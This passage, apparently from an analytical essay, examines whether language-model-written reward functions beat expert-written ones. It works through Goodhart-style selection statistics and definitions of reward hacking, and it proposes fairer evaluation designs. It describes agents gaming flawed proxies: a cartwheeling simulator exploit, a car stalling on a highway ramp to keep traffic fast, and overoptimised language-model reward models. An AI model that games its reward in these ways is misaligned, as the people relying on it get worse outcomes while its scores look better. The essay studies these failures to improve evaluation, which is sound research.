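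- Both sides searched about equally hard. Eureka chose from up to 400 candidates per task, while the benchmark's designers supplied one.
- Where groups compete, F weighs them as people intended. In the Decision-Language Model study, the formula for a "slight" preference counted a favoured mother 21 times as much as any other. (That formula also set the highest possible score, so no model could have beaten it.)

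How hard each side searched matters only if F fails to capture everything the owner wanted. In that case, a search that keeps the highest score tends to keep a large error too.

### The best of 400

Suppose each candidate reward produces a robot with some true value to its owner, and F measures that value with an error:

F = intent + error

Suppose also that, across the candidates, intent and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. F then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 400 independent normal draws is on average 2.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.2 on F. Its expected value to the owner is

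intent = F × var(intent) / (var(intent) + var(error))

The fraction here is a half, so the winner scores about 2.1 on intent. With a less accurate metric that has four times the error variance, the fraction is a fifth. The winner then scores higher on F, at about 6.6, but the robot is worse, scoring only about 1.3 on intent.

The fraction of the gain that is real doesn't depend on the number of candidates. An engineer who tries four rewards and keeps the one with the highest F gets about 1.5 on F and 0.7 on intent, so half of that gain is real too. Trying more candidates still helps in this model, but F then overstates the result by more.

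An expert who doesn't select on F could do better than her score suggests. Say she tries ten designs, watches the robots and picks the one that best serves the intent. That robot averages 1.5 on intent and the same on F, because she hasn't selected for error. With equal variances, the language model's robot is ahead by 2.7 on F but by only 0.6 on intent. With four times the error variance, it is ahead by 5.1 on F and slightly behind on intent.

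These figures are only illustrative, since Eureka's candidates aren't independent draws. Ma and colleagues also retrained each winning reward five times, which removes the part of the error that came from a lucky training run. Retraining doesn't correct mistakes in F itself. F will still count a robot as having poured the water if it holds a full kettle level beside the bucket.

The human ratings in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* allow a very rough estimate of the fraction of a gain that is real. In this model, that fraction equals the square of the correlation between F and intent. If we treat completion ratings as a measure of intent, about 60% of a gain on Meta-World would be real, compared with about 7% on HumanoidBench. Errors in the ratings bias both figures downward, but the researchers chose clips with a wide range of scores, which probably biases them upward.

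### When selection gains nothing

The calculation assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this difference matters when someone accepts only candidates whose score is above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. Suppose the errors are independent of the true value. If they are light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted candidates keeps rising. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough compared with the true values, that average returns to the average of all candidates, because nearly every accepted candidate scored high because of one huge error.

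A single bug can have a similar effect. Suppose one candidate in a hundred triggers a fault that adds 20 points to F without benefiting the owner. Among 400 candidates, there is a 98% chance that at least one triggers the fault, in which case one that does will almost certainly win. The winner is then the best of about four candidates rather than 400, so it scores about 0.7 on intent instead of 2.1. If the fault also lowers the intent score by 2 points, the winner scores about −1.3, which is worse than picking a candidate at random.

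Physics simulators do have faults like this. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions an agent in HalfCheetah, a standard running task, that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

A success rate can't go above 100%, which rules out enormous errors. But when many candidates reach 100%, F can't show which of them is best. Kwa and colleagues also warn that, in practice, errors don't seem to be independent of true value. In the cube example, gripping harder raised F by preventing slips but lowered the robot's value by damaging the cube. Such an error can leave the owner worse off even if it isn't especially large.

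### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two rank in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is a policy's expected total reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the owner's true reward form a hackable pair, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. Leaving out the kitchen can make the proxy score two policies equally, but it never reverses their order.

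That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans the kitchen earns 0.6 from the proxy and is worth 0.6 to the owner. One that cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen every time earns 0.5 but is worth 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, once all random policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value.

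By this standard, nearly every F and nearly every expert's reward in these studies is hackable with respect to the intent. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, because a reward counts as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, even if a search is unlikely to find it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) has a narrower definition that suits comparisons with experts better. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy:

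J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(base policy)

If the base policy is the robot trained on the expert's reward, the question is whether maximizing F would leave the owner with a worse robot than that one, as it did with the crushed cube.

### Stronger agents and stronger searches

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the best-known experiments on this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated settings and used them to train agents of different strengths, mainly by varying the size of the neural network. In one setting, the agent controls a car merging onto a busy highway. The true reward increases as commutes get shorter, but the proxy increases with average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so traffic on the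 highway stayed fast while the car's passengers were stuck.

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it dropped suddenly as the agents became stronger. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, but less so for trained agents than for agents at the start of training. A metric that looks accurate on ordinary behaviour can therefore be much less accurate at the high scores a good search reaches.

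Whether one of the five failures counts as a failure depends on whose intent we use to judge it. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy was the patient's health risk, while the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, because a poorer patient may have to choose the cheapest plan. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which a patient who can easily afford insulin would consider an improvement.

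These agents were small and trained directly on the flawed proxy. Later results are more mixed on whether stronger models overoptimise more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports language model experiments in which one rating model stood in for human judges and a second served as the proxy. Too much optimisation against the proxy lowered the first model's ratings, and the relationship between the two ratings was similar whether the researchers trained on the proxy or used it to pick the best of several answers. But larger language models did not overoptimise noticeably more than smaller ones.

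In Eureka and similar systems, the robot trains on rewards that a language model wrote for the task, and F only selects among them. This may offer some protection, since a model trained on a great deal of text about running is unlikely to write a reward for cartwheels. A search through random formulas would have no tendency to avoid such rewards. No study has measured how much this helps, and the HumanoidBench robots show that it isn't always enough.

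The BIRD paper hypothesizes that the gap between scores and natural behaviour will widen as these systems get stronger, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The same model wrote every reward in the study, so the data can't show whether a stronger model would make the gap larger.

### Experts also overfit their rewards

People who design rewards by trial and error are also doing a small search. In the study by Booth and colleagues, participants each tried about four different rewards in an hour. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. The researchers counted participants as overfitting if a reward they had rejected beat their final choice with at least one of three standard learning algorithms.

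The test counted a reward as overfit over a difference of only about four steps without hunger in a 200-step episode. It also replaced each participant's own algorithm and settings with standard ones, for which the final reward may not have been designed. Still, some of the differences were large. With one algorithm, a participant's rejected reward kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, compared with 0.2 for the submitted reward.

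The experts' rewards also depended on the situations they had in mind. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, the best policy under 25 of the 30 rewards was the right one. When they were in opposite corners, this was true of only 14. Booth and colleagues also cite a survey of autonomous driving research in which every publication reported designing its reward by trial and error.

An expert's reward doesn't necessarily capture the intent. If F is unreliable and nobody has checked the expert's robot in any other way, both rewards are in doubt, and we can't assume that the expert's is better aligned.

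### What a higher score can still show

A higher score is usually some evidence of a better robot. In the normal model, if two candidates are drawn at random, the one with the higher F also has the higher intent 75% of the time when the error and intent variances are equal. This falls to 65% when the error variance is four times the intent variance, and rises to 85% when it is a quarter of the intent variance.

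A higher score is the strongest evidence of better alignment when F covers nearly everything people want. In the KeyCorridor grid world, people only want the agent to complete the task, so the large average lead of Claude Opus 5's rewards over the hand-written reward is good evidence that they also serve the intent better.

Model-written rewards are readable code, so an engineer can notice that a formula omits grip force, add a penalty and retrain. Hand-written rewards share this advantage over a neural network whose calculation can't be read. But it can be hard to tell from the code what behavior a reward will produce. The rewards in Booth and colleagues' study consisted of only four numbers, and more than half of the participants still wrote one whose best policy was wrong. Predicting a robot's behavior from twenty lines of reward code is harder. If the search continues after the engineer's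 correction, F must also include the new penalty, or the search may discard it.

Su, Sun and Yu (2026) go much further in *The End of Reward Engineering*, arguing that hand-written rewards are becoming obsolete for teams of agents and that goals stated in language bring "human alignment by default". They argue that language models can infer what people mean by a phrase such as "collaborate efficiently" because they have learned from human writing, and that a manager can review and approve a goal written in plain words.

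A model may well think of requirements that an engineer would forget. But the agents train on code that the model derives from the sentence, so a manager who approves the sentence hasn't checked that code. Task descriptions also tend to state the goal and omit most of how to achieve it. Su and colleagues themselves list ambiguous language and unsafe rewards among the unsolved problems. Their main evidence that models write good rewards is Eureka's 83%, which is based on scores on F.

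### A test that would bear on alignment

In a better test, the people the robot will affect would decide what counts as good behaviour before anyone writes a reward. For the scratching arm in Assistax, people who need such care and their carers would say what a good scratch is, how much force should disqualify a robot, and how much speed they would give up for a gentler touch. The organisers would publish these criteria in advance so that nobody could adjust them to suit the results.

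Human experts and language models would then receive the same written criteria, simulator and learning algorithm. Each would get the same number of training runs, for example 40, as in BIRD, and the same information after every run. Experts working with a language model would also be worth including, because this is a realistic alternative to either working alone.

The organisers would keep some measurements out of the search, such as peak force and performance when the patient moves an arm. The designers would know from the criteria that these things matter, but they couldn't use the measurements to select rewards. If the model's robots lead on both F and the withheld measures, the lead is probably real. A lead on F alone probably comes from gaps in F.

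Finally, people from the affected groups would compare pairs of robots, one trained on each kind of reward, without knowing which is which. They would need force readings alongside the video, because BIRD's raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right spot. Choosing between two robots may also be easier than rating each one. When BIRD's raters saw a clip a second time without warning, they repeated their completion rating 84% of the time but their naturalness rating only 62%.

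The test would need many independent searches, since extra raters can't make up for having only one pair of robots. If people prefer one kind of robot in 75% of all possible pairs, a test with 30 pairs, or 60 searches, has about an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. BIRD's 214 searches on Assistax took about 1,600 hours on high-end graphics processors, so 60 would take roughly 450. Finding enough experts willing to work on a reward through 40 training runs would probably be harder than getting the computing time.

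A similar test for ARMMAN would have mothers and health workers set the criteria. They would have to say how many weeks of listening among other mothers they would give up for one more week in a favoured group, and the results would have to be reported separately for each group. A natural measure to withhold is whether the women still take calcium tablets after giving birth, which interviewers already recorded in the SAHELI trial.

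### The experiments proposed by Su and colleagues

Su and colleagues propose five experiments to test their thesis but have not run them. One compares expert rewards with model-written rewards, with and without revision, on tasks where several agents must cooperate. It has some features that Eureka's comparison lacked. Other automated methods, including an evolutionary search, would help show how much of any gain comes from the search and how much from the language model. New versions of the tasks would reduce the chance that the model had already seen them. The researchers would also record how many hours people spend on design and do ten training runs per condition.

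The expert rewards, however, would come from published baselines, so a model could revise its reward while the expert's stayed fixed. Su and colleagues recognise that old baselines may be weak and plan to have specialists check them. That would rule out the worst ones, but it wouldn't give the experts as many attempts to improve their rewards. The experiment would measure success, coordination, learning speed and design time. These measures include collisions, which many owners would care about, but nobody would judge the agents' behaviour. Elsewhere, Su and colleagues call for measures of whether behaviour matches its description, and this experiment would be a good place to use one.

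Their experiment on human alignment would have sixty participants, a third of them specialists in the field of application, such as logistics managers. Each would do the same kinds of task twice, once with about 20 lines of reward code and once with a two-sentence description of the goal. They would predict what the agents will do in five new situations, work out why an agent on video misbehaves, and suggest a correction. Accurate predictions from the description would be some evidence that the code does what the description says.

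It would be weaker evidence about intent, because people can correctly predict behaviour they don't want. The participants also compare two ways of describing a goal rather than agents trained on expert-written and model-written rewards. Su and colleagues could address both problems by showing the same 60 people unlabelled videos of agents trained on each kind of reward and asking which agent they would rather have working for them.
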